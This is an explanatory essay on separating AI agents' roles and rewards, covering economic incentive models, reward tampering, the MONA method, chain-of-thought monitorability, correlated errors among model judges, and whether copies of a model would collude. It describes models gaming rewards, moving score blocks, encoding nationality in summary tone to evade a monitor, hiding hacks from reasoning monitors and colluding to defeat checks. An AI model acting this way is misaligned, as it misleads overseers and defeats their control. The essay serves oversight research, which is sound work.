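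Summaries can mislead even when nobody intends them to. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides, advises developers to pass on the original files, because each retelling tends to lose the sources, qualifications and open questions first. This is teaching advice, not a measurement, but it also applies to the arbitrator who reads a doctor's notes. If the first agent writes "the login problem is fixed" and omits that it tested only one browser, a reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to ask about other browsers.

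Memory can later undo the separation. If a subagent keeps its history between tasks, text from an untrusted page in the first task is still in its context during the second. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore warn against carrying history over. A shared notes file has the same effect as the bank's file in the Chinese Wall example, because one agent can write information there that another should not see.

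The opposite mistake is to give the reviewer too little information. If a user tells the first agent to keep all records for seven years, and the agent writes a tidy program that deletes them after five, a reviewer who sees only the program has no reason to object. In Song's experiment, reviewers in a new session found 13% of the errors about whether the work suited its setting, while a first review in the old session found 18%. But reviewers in a new session who also had the original request found only 9%. Song did not test these differences, and they may be noise, so it is not clear that more background would have helped.

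A reasonable compromise is to give the reviewer the user's own words, the finished work and the test results, but leave out the first agent's account of why the work is good. New York's transplant advisers similarly decided that a donor's advocates had to know about the recipient to protect the donor. The reviewer also needs a way to report that it can't tell, like the "unclear" option in L3M's quarantined reader. If it can only approve or reject, it has to guess whenever it lacks information it needs, and whoever reads the verdict can't distinguish the guess from a judgement.

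## Dividing what each agent is rewarded for

A reviewing agent with a fresh context and no power to deploy anything may still approve bad work if its training rewarded approval. Economists have long studied a similar problem in firms, where an employer can rarely measure everything an employee is supposed to do.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils answers to questions on the state tests. Coding agents have similarly opened folders containing the tests used to grade them.

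In a simple version of the model, a worker divides their time between a task the employer can measure and one the employer cannot. The worker is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage and will divide them as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task earns extra pay, so even a small bonus leads the worker to spend all their time on it.

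Suppose the job is worth *m* × *u* to the employer, so it is worth nothing if the worker neglects either task. At a fixed wage, the worker spends four hours on each task and the job is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus, the worker might spend ten hours on the measured task and none on the other, making the job worth 10 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured task is essential and the worker finds an hour of either task equally tiring. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time. Homeowners can't measure care and attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from both.

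If the tasks are not interchangeable, some bonus may be right. The best bonus is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂² / *C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the employer of slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the strain of further effort on the other, while *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the noise in the measurement. If *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ are all 1 and there is no noise, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks do not affect each other (*C*₁₂ = 0). It falls to 0.5 when *C*₁₂ is 0.5, and rises to 1.5 when *C*₁₂ is −0.5, because a negative *C*₁₂ means that work on one task makes the other easier.

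An employer with two workers can also redesign their jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other should get the rest, with weak bonuses, even if the two workers are identical. Workers shift effort toward whichever task pays more per hour, so a strong bonus for one task forces the employer to pay equally strong bonuses for every other task in the same job. Bonuses for hard-to-measure tasks depend largely on luck, and workers want extra pay for bearing that risk.

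The proof assumes that the employer can group tasks in any way, but often they can't be separated. A factory worker can always make more parts per hour by making them worse, so the employer can't assign quantity to one worker and quality to another. The proof also assumes that workers dislike risk, which has no obvious counterpart in an AI model. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the same case for weak incentives applies when workers can waste effort on manipulating the measure, as AI agents can.

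The model fits the separation in medicine fairly well. Organs are easy to count, but it is hard to measure how carefully a doctor judged a dying patient's chances. Judging those chances and procuring organs should therefore be separate jobs, and only the procurement organization should face targets like the federal donation rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should restrict employees' side activities most where their main work is hardest to measure. This is an argument against the paid posts promoting donation that some European intensive care doctors hold.

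### Two advocates instead of one investigator

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the tasks compete only for the worker's time. In other cases, success at one task cancels success at the other. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why it can then be better to hire two people, each arguing for one side, than to hire one person to investigate both.

Suppose a hospital is reviewing its standard dose of a painkiller. Evidence that patients are still in pain would justify raising it, and evidence of side effects would justify lowering it. If the hospital gets both kinds of evidence or neither, it leaves the dose unchanged. The hospital can't see how hard anyone searches, so it offers an investigator a bonus if the dose changes. An investigator who finds evidence that patients are still in pain can get the bonus by stopping there, and could only lose it by looking for side effects.

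The investigator has little reason to do both searches, even when the hospital requires a commitment in advance. If each search succeeds 40% of the time, one search earns the bonus with probability 0.4. Two searches earn it with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, the chance that exactly one succeeds, so the second search adds only eight percentage points. If a search costs the investigator $100 of effort, the bonus must be at least 100 / 0.08 = $1,250 to make the second one worthwhile. At that bonus, the hospital pays $600 on average.

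Two advocates avoid this problem if one earns a bonus only when the dose goes up and the other only when it goes down. Each earns the bonus with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so about $417 is enough, and the hospital pays $200 on average for the same two searches. If searches succeed more than half the time, no bonus for a change will make a single investigator do both searches, because the second then lowers the chance of a change.

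This result depends on several conditions. The hospital has to base pay on the decision rather than the evidence, because otherwise it could pay one investigator for each finding. It must be able to check the evidence and have no stake in the answer. The advocates also have to search without knowing each other's results. An advocate who knew that the other had found patients in pain could at best keep the dose where it is, and would earn nothing for that unless the hospital paid for it too.

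The main drawback is that advocates have a reason to conceal evidence. If the advocate for a higher dose finds side effects, the hospital will learn of them only if the other advocate finds them too, which happens 40% of the time in this example. A single investigator with evidence on both sides also has a reason to hide half of it, with no opponent who might find it. The advocates could also agree to share their bonuses and stop searching. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to pay that depends on the information provided as well as the decision, and concludes that the decision maker does best with advocates who already favour the side they argue for, partly because they cost less to hire.

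A developer could similarly reward one agent for finding faults in a program and another for showing that the alleged faults are harmless. Concealment is easier to detect here because a log can record every file each agent opened. But advocacy suits only questions on which both sides deserve a hearing, so a hospital should not appoint someone to argue that a patient's treatment should stop because others need the organs.

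### Rating a different action from the one taken

A bonus works on people who know about it and want it. *Reinforcement learning*, a common way to train AI models, does not depend on either. The model acts, something scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well in a way the designer would not want.

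*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can alter their own scores. For example, an assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might learn to change what the user wants into something easier to provide. In *decoupled approval*, the agent picks two actions independently at each step, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and only that rating affects its training.

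Suppose an agent is equally likely to work or to tamper. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the recorded score.

| Which action the supervisor rates | Average recorded score for working | Average recorded score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent takes | 1 | 10 |
| A separately chosen action | 6 | 5 |

With the usual method, training would quickly favour tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating, so tampering raises the average rating of both actions by 5, and working still has the higher average.

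Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the agent's score, and the agent could move them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward for the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
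| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| A score the agent could not reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval, which trained the agent on one step at a time, so it had no reason to seek out the blocks. Decoupling then removed the advantage of moving blocks the agent happened to pass. The remaining 6% was probably accidental, since agents that couldn't tamper with their scores disturbed the blocks just as often.

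The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee holds only if tampering changes every rating by the same amount. An assistant that persuaded its supervisor to approve of persuasion would violate this condition, because it would raise some ratings more than others. The supervisor in the experiment was also unrealistically good, because its ratings came from a model trained on the true scores.

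### Training one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind took up the idea of single steps in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method addresses reward hacks in which one step sets up another and neither would work alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on its own reward and on all the rewards that follow. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, step *i* of *T* trains on

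*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T.

MONA replaces the later rewards with *a*ᵢ, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ.

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. Because no step is credited with the rewards of later steps, the steps are somewhat like the work of separate employees, even though the same weights produce them all.

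In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that was graded by those tests. The model also earned a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on hidden ones. Both versions received the same rewards, differing only in whether the reward for the program also trained the model's test-writing. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave it room to improve, so its starting point was somewhat artificial.

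In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a Welsh teacher whom the data marked for acceptance, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described her as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described her as having "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never flagged a problem. The model trained with MONA made decisions that were about as good as they could be without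 knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

The reward for a correct decision also affected the summary, and that reward, not the monitor, pushed the model to conceal nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone. They think the original model already tended to avoid the subject.

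The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. Agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera, and agents trained with MONA did not.

The overseer has to judge steps by prediction rather than by results. Farquhar and colleagues tried an alternative for the loans. A frozen copy of the model, which received no further training, made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The model in training soon learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and the reward hacking returned.

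MONA also has drawbacks. An agent won't learn strategies that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts first took for a blunder and that an overseer would have discouraged. MONA doesn't stop hacks that take only one step, such as the special cases that Claude models wrote into their code in Ghosh's experiments. And the agent still has a reason to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

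In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of the time because they could do only limited harm. Agents have since broken into another company's systems during an evaluation, so the advice may be out of date.

There is little later evidence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the released data for the camera game and confirmed that an agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. The agent trained with MONA never did, and it behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, the result is weak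 evidence about whether MONA works with realistic overseers.

### How training pressure spreads within a model

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can have another model read this reasoning for signs of misconduct. But OpenAI found that strongly supervising the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions and continue misbehaving. One response is to divide the reward, so that developers score only the answer during training.

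Keeping the two apart is hard even as an engineering task. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported that it accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure but as a result considered the reasoning a much less trustworthy guide to the models' intentions.

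Even without such an error, rewarding the answer can change the reasoning in two ways. First, the same weights produce both, so an adjustment that makes answers look more innocent may do the same to the reasoning. Second, the reasoning comes before the answer and influences it, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tended to precede a high score. The loan summaries changed in the second way.

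Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite several papers, including Drori et al. (2025), in which pressure from a monitor made the reasoning less revealing. In their own experiments, they used no monitor during training and rewarded only the output. They trained three models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a faulty one. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it.

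Models trained on the faulty rewards hacked in at least 93% of cases on two of the tasks and in 59% to 67% of cases on the third, a programming task. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. Some models reasoned carefully about staying within the word limit and then wrote up to three times that length.

The models seem to have kept reasoning about the instructions while training changed what they did, so they did not necessarily learn to lie in their reasoning. But a developer who relies on that reasoning as evidence is misled either way. The faulty rewards were unusually perverse, since they contradicted the instructions or built in a hidden bias, and a reward that is only slightly wrong might have a smaller effect.

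Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to add a description of what the reward favours to the model's instructions during training. The description is another model's guess, based on outputs with high and low scores. The trained models still hacked the reward, but their reasoning mentioned the real aim much more often, including remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Success at monitoring rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

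A more direct remedy would be to use separate models for the reasoning and the answer. If only the answering model trains on the answer's score, adjusting its weights cannot alter the reasoning. But the reasoning model never learns which reasoning leads to good answers. If the developer solves this by also rewarding the reasoning model for the final answer, the second kind of pressure returns, as it would between any two agents whose rewards depend on the same result.

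### Separate roles with a joint reward

*Maestro* (2025) reports that most existing methods for training a team of agents reward the team as a whole, which does not show what each agent contributed. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) describes a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester that share one objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, includes a system that trains one set of weights to be both planner and worker. The agents in these systems may have different names, tools and contexts, but their rewards do not separate their roles.

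A joint reward is harmless if it measures the right thing. A reviewer that shares in a team's success gains by rejecting bad work, provided that bad work always counts as a failure. The trouble begins when the final check misses some of it. Suppose a writer and a reviewer both score 1 if a change to a program goes into use and passes a later check, −1 if it goes into use and fails, and 0 if the reviewer rejects it. The reviewer can tell that a change is bad, and the later check catches bad changes with probability *c*. Approving the change then scores, on average,

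(1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*.

If the check catches only 20% of bad changes, approving a bad change scores 0.6 on average and rejecting it scores 0, so training teaches the reviewer to approve work it could have recognised as bad. This happens whenever *c* is below one half. A developer can lower that threshold to 20% by raising the penalty for a failure from 1 to 4, but choosing the right penalty requires knowing how often the check misses bad changes, and a developer who knew which ones it missed would have little need for the reviewer.

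Researchers who train teams of agents know that shared rewards cause problems, but they mostly worry about wasted effort. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents" that contribute little and rely on the others. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that when agents share a final reward, one that harms the result gets the same reward as one that helps. The usual solution is to estimate each agent's contribution, for instance by asking what the team would have scored without it.

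This can remove the reward for laziness, but it doesn't remove the conflict. In the example, the team scores 0 without the reviewer's approval and 0.6 on average with it, so a method that credits each agent with its contribution would reward the reviewer for approving the bad change.

A developer could separate the rewards by scoring the reviewer on whether its verdicts, including rejections, match those of an independent audit, regardless of what happens to the change afterwards. The audit can cover a small random sample, so it can be much more thorough than a check on every change. If the writer is trained on the reviewer's approval, it may learn to write changes that look good to the reviewer, as the loan model learned to sway a frozen copy of itself. This can happen even if the reviewer's reward is sound or the reviewer has no reward at all. It would be safer to train the writer on tests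 that neither agent can see and to use the reviewer's verdict only to decide whether the change goes into use.

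## Whether agents built on the same model are independent

A reviewing agent can have its own permissions, context and reward but share weights with the agent whose work it reviews. The two may then make the same mistakes without communicating, or they may *collude*, cooperating in a way that defeats the purpose of separating them.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one checker's misses are no guide to the other's. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same faults. Both miss a given fault with probability

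*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

The table shows the result when each checker misses 10% of faults.

| Correlation (*r*) | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

At *r* = 0.6, the second checker catches only about a third of the faults that the first one missed, while an independent checker would catch nine-tenths. Assuming independence underestimates shared misses by a larger factor when the checkers are more accurate. If each misses 1% of faults, independent checkers would both miss one fault in 10,000, but at *r* = 0.6 they both miss about 60.

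A developer can estimate *r* by planting known faults. If two agents each miss 100 of 1,000 planted faults, including 64 that both miss, *r* is (0.064 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.6.

Copies of a model do not produce identical output, because the output is partly random. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors from the earlier experiment on fresh-context review. When the same model reviewed the work in two separate sessions, about 52% of the errors found in either session were found in both. For pairs of different models, the overlap was between 37% and 46%. A second copy therefore adds some new findings, and a different model adds somewhat more.

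### How alike the mistakes of different models are

Using models from several companies is the obvious way to lower *r*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

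Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them. A developer who paired those two models would, in effect, have had only one checker despite using two suppliers.

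These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *r*. Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong answers would tempt people too. But whatever the reason, a checker that chooses the same wrong answer as the author will not catch the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also studied models marking other models' answers without an answer key. A marker passes a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and fails a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. As a result, markers overrated models weaker than themselves, especially some from their own company, and underrated stronger ones.

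Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure called *error consistency*:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 92.8%, *k* is (0.928 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.6. For two models that are wrong equally often, *k* is the same as *r*. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to take each model's confidence into account.

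They then had nine models mark answers from 39 models. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, against the small Qwen model's 41%.

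Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This complicates oversight, because developers usually want their best models to do the checking. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also reports shared blind spots within and across six model families, and more undeserved approval where dependence was stronger.

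A panel of many models suffers from the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

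9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With more models of the same kind, the figure approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, and never exceeds it.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

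People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. However, Kohli's adjustment for difficult items explains only a small part of the shortfall. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 independent votes. This suggests people's errors overlap less than models' do, although the comparison favors people because the answer key was based on their own majority.

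Shared errors can also make a system too strict. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had judged independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have gotten no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none.

### Preference for familiar work

A checker may also rate work that resembles its own too highly. Researchers call this *self-preference*, and it is easy to measure badly, because a good model's answers should score well even with an unbiased checker.

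Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers, none of which the judge had written. The Qwen judge's support was 16 percentage points higher for Qwen's answers than for other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the best. A fairer test compares different judges on the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, so the bias was 7.6 points. The Yi judge had looked unbiased on the first measure only because Yi's answers were weak. On the fairer test, its bias was also 7.6 points, while Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4.

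Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for their own family. They predicted text from that family more accurately, giving each piece of a word about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

Results for medical answers are similar. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. This preference fell by about 8% when the judges learned which model had written each answer, so hiding the names would not have helped. The judges seem to have responded mainly to the text. Labels did matter when models scored one another's story ingredients, but those had no writing style.

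Experiments on self-preference have had mixed results. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the models it tested on tasks with images. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma and a Llama judge favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) detected no preference in any of three families after subtracting human scores.

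A bias of a few points is unlikely to make a reviewer pass a program that plainly fails, but it can decide a close case. Answer order was a larger problem in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, where judges changed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

### Side deals between supervisor and worker

Agents can make the same mistakes and find each other's prose familiar without cooperating. Economists have a theory of what happens when a supervisor and a worker do cooperate. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) set out an early version that led to a well-known 1986 model.

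In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, so an engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults. If the engineer and the worker exchange nothing, a fixed wage is enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The owner can then cut the worker's pay for every fault reported.

Now suppose each reported fault costs the worker $100. Both the worker and the engineer gain if the worker does the engineer a favour worth $50 and the engineer leaves a fault out of the report. If the owner has no other evidence of quality, the reports become worthless, and the owner would do as well without an engineer. The owner could outbid the worker by paying the engineer more than $100 per reported fault, but then the engineer might start inventing faults.

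The favours are seldom money, which would be easy to trace. Workers may avoid striking under a friendly foreman, and defence contractors give jobs to officials who have dealt with them. No court would enforce such a bargain, so it depends mostly on people dealing with each other repeatedly. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations move supervisors around, hire outside consultants and rely on rigid rules. A supervisor who can only divide a fixed sum among workers also can't trade praise for favours with all of them at once. Tirole doubts that an extra layer of checking is enough, because the new checkers, such as a special police force that monitors the police, would need monitoring too.

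Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the case in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to inspect the work. Among AI agents, this should be easier to detect than a reviewer that reads a file and then misreports it, because a log can show that a reviewer never opened the file.

A joint reward has the same effect on AI agents as a bribe has on people, although agents have no use for a bribe itself. Agents with separate rewards can still exchange favours by approving each other's requests.

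Dividing the supervisor's job may also help. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that when regulators may serve the firm they regulate instead of the public, splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring among several of them can limit the damage, even though none of them is trustworthy. Intuitively, a regulator who knows only part of what the firm wants to hide has less to sell. The result depends on competition between the regulators and on particular assumptions about the deals they offer. If two regulators acted as one, the firm would again be dealing with a single regulator who knew everything, and two copies of a model might come close to that.

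### Would capable AI systems collude?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that anyone who does not know how to reach a goal safely with one AI should not expect to do so with several. Paul Christiano, who also works on AI safety, rejects this in *On heterogeneous objectives*. He argues that developers cannot write down a score for everything they care about, so they train different parts of a system on simpler objectives. A self-driving car, for example, has separate parts for vision, route planning and control, so nobody has had to define good driving precisely.

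Christiano regards collusion as the most serious objection and illustrates it with two agents that can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1, but if the other agent intervenes, the thief loses 2 and the other agent earns 1. In a single round, each would stop the other, so it seems nobody would steal.

If the agents meet every day, however, both can steal and look away, earning 1 a day each. An agent that breaks this truce earns 2 today, for its own theft and for stopping the other's, but nothing afterwards if neither agent dares to steal again. Let *δ* be the value the agent places on each day relative to the day before. Keeping the truce is worth

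1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *δ*),

which is at least 2 whenever *δ* is at least ½. An agent that cares only about today would break the truce at once. Preventing repeated meetings may still not be enough, because agents that could make binding promises or predict each other's reasoning might reach the same arrangement in one round.

Christiano's answer is that the standard training method does not seem to produce such truces. *Stochastic gradient descent* changes a model slightly after each case so that it would have scored better on that case, and it takes what the other agent did as given. If stopping the theft would have scored better, training pushes the model towards stopping it, even if that ruins a profitable truce. Under simplifying assumptions, there is a guarantee:

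∑ ℓ(*f*ᵢ(*B*ᵢ), *B*ᵢ) ≤ ∑ ℓ(*f*′(*B*ᵢ), *B*ᵢ) + *R*.

*B*ᵢ is the situation in round *i*, *f*ᵢ is the model at that point, ℓ is its loss (lower is better), and *f*′ is any fixed alternative. Because *R* grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the model over time does about as well, on average, as the best alternative would have done in the same situations. A model that repeatedly failed to intervene would do worse than one that intervened.

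Christiano limits this argument to agents trained to choose good immediate actions, with any longer view coming from human judgement. Several agents that each pursue long-term goals would probably serve some compromise between those goals. Training might also happen to produce a system with aims of its own that colludes even though collusion was never rewarded. These limits matter a good deal now because developers often train agents on the outcome of a long task.

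Eric Drexler, who has long argued for building AI as a collection of services, relies more on how people arrange the systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes an organisation in which some systems propose plans, others criticise the plans, and people choose among them. Specialised agents then carry out the steps while other systems monitor the agents. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to copies of one model.

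| Easier | Harder | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors need to take part | Many need to take part | Many copies may behave like one actor |
| Partial cooperation is enough | One defector spoils it | A lone defector is unlikely |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same training, though instructions can differ |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | A developer can restrict messages |
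| Repeated dealings, visible actions | Single decisions, little visibility | A developer can start a new copy each time |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | They lack that shared knowledge | Same general knowledge, possibly different contexts |

Diverse checkers could stop more false reports than copies of one model. Suppose five checkers each have a 50% chance of accepting a false report, and a single objection stops it. The report passes in about 3% of cases (0.5⁵) if the checkers decide independently, but in 50% if they are copies that always decide alike. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler distinguishes his approach from schemes that assemble many instances of one model, because those schemes lack diverse and competing systems.

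Critics reply that copies have little reason to betray one another. In this example, two agents each decide whether to report the other's misconduct, and the table shows what the first agent gains.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2 | 0 |
| Reports | 3 | 1 |

An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by reporting, whatever the other does. A copy that expects its twin to reason exactly as it does compares only the two outcomes in which both make the same choice, 2 and 1, and stays silent. Critics add that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system treats the other's choice as fixed.

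They also doubt that developers can limit communication when so many models work over the internet, or keep the models' knowledge separate when language models learn from much of the same text. Their broadest argument is that systems far more capable than people would look for any arrangement that suits them all, and might find one the designers had ruled out. Each system could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate and act on that estimate without exchanging a message.

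Drexler's side accepts that, for some purposes, a developer must treat copies as a single source of information. But restricting messages between copies still has some effect, because one copy cannot tell from the shared weights what another has just read. Drexler needs to show only that some safe arrangement exists, so an unsafe example does not refute the argument. Critics find this claim too weak to guide developers, who may build a single general system long before anyone assembles a suitable collection of specialised ones.

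The critics seem to be right about copies of the same model, at least where safety depends on one agent's willingness to expose another. Drexler's conditions are plausible for diverse systems, but the evidence on shared errors suggests that real diversity is harder to get than the number of companies selling models would imply. Experiments on weaker models cannot settle the dispute about far more capable systems, because that dispute depends on how those systems would reason about one another.

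### Copies that help each other past a check

Agents can defeat a check together without agreeing to. In Google DeepMind's loan experiment, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, though nobody had told it to. This happened because the reward for later decisions also trained the summaries.

This supports Christiano's distinction between training on immediate actions and training on later results. It also shows that collusion does not require both parties to have an incentive, since the model learned to influence a frozen copy that had nothing to gain.

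Seeing another agent's verdict may be enough to spoil a check. Song describes a pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Song attributes the benefit of a more successful design to restricting what each role could see, not to having more roles.

Neither experiment shows an agent recognising a copy of itself and choosing to protect it. To test for that, researchers could give a checker the same faulty work several times, varying whether the author is a copy of the checker and whether a bad report would harm the author. If the checker approved the work more often only when the author was a copy and a bad report would harm it, a shared blind spot could not explain the difference.

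### Different models, different training and limited contact

A reviewer from another company seems to help. In Song's experiment, one review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better alone than the original model reviewing its own work.

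This tradeoff is clearer in numbers. When two checkers miss faults at different rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, both miss a fault with probability

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

The table assumes a first checker that misses 10% of faults. It uses the correlation of 0.39 from Kohli's panel, which did a different task, so the results are only illustrative.

| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation | Both miss |
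|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% |
| A different model, equally good | 10% | 0.39 | 4.5% |
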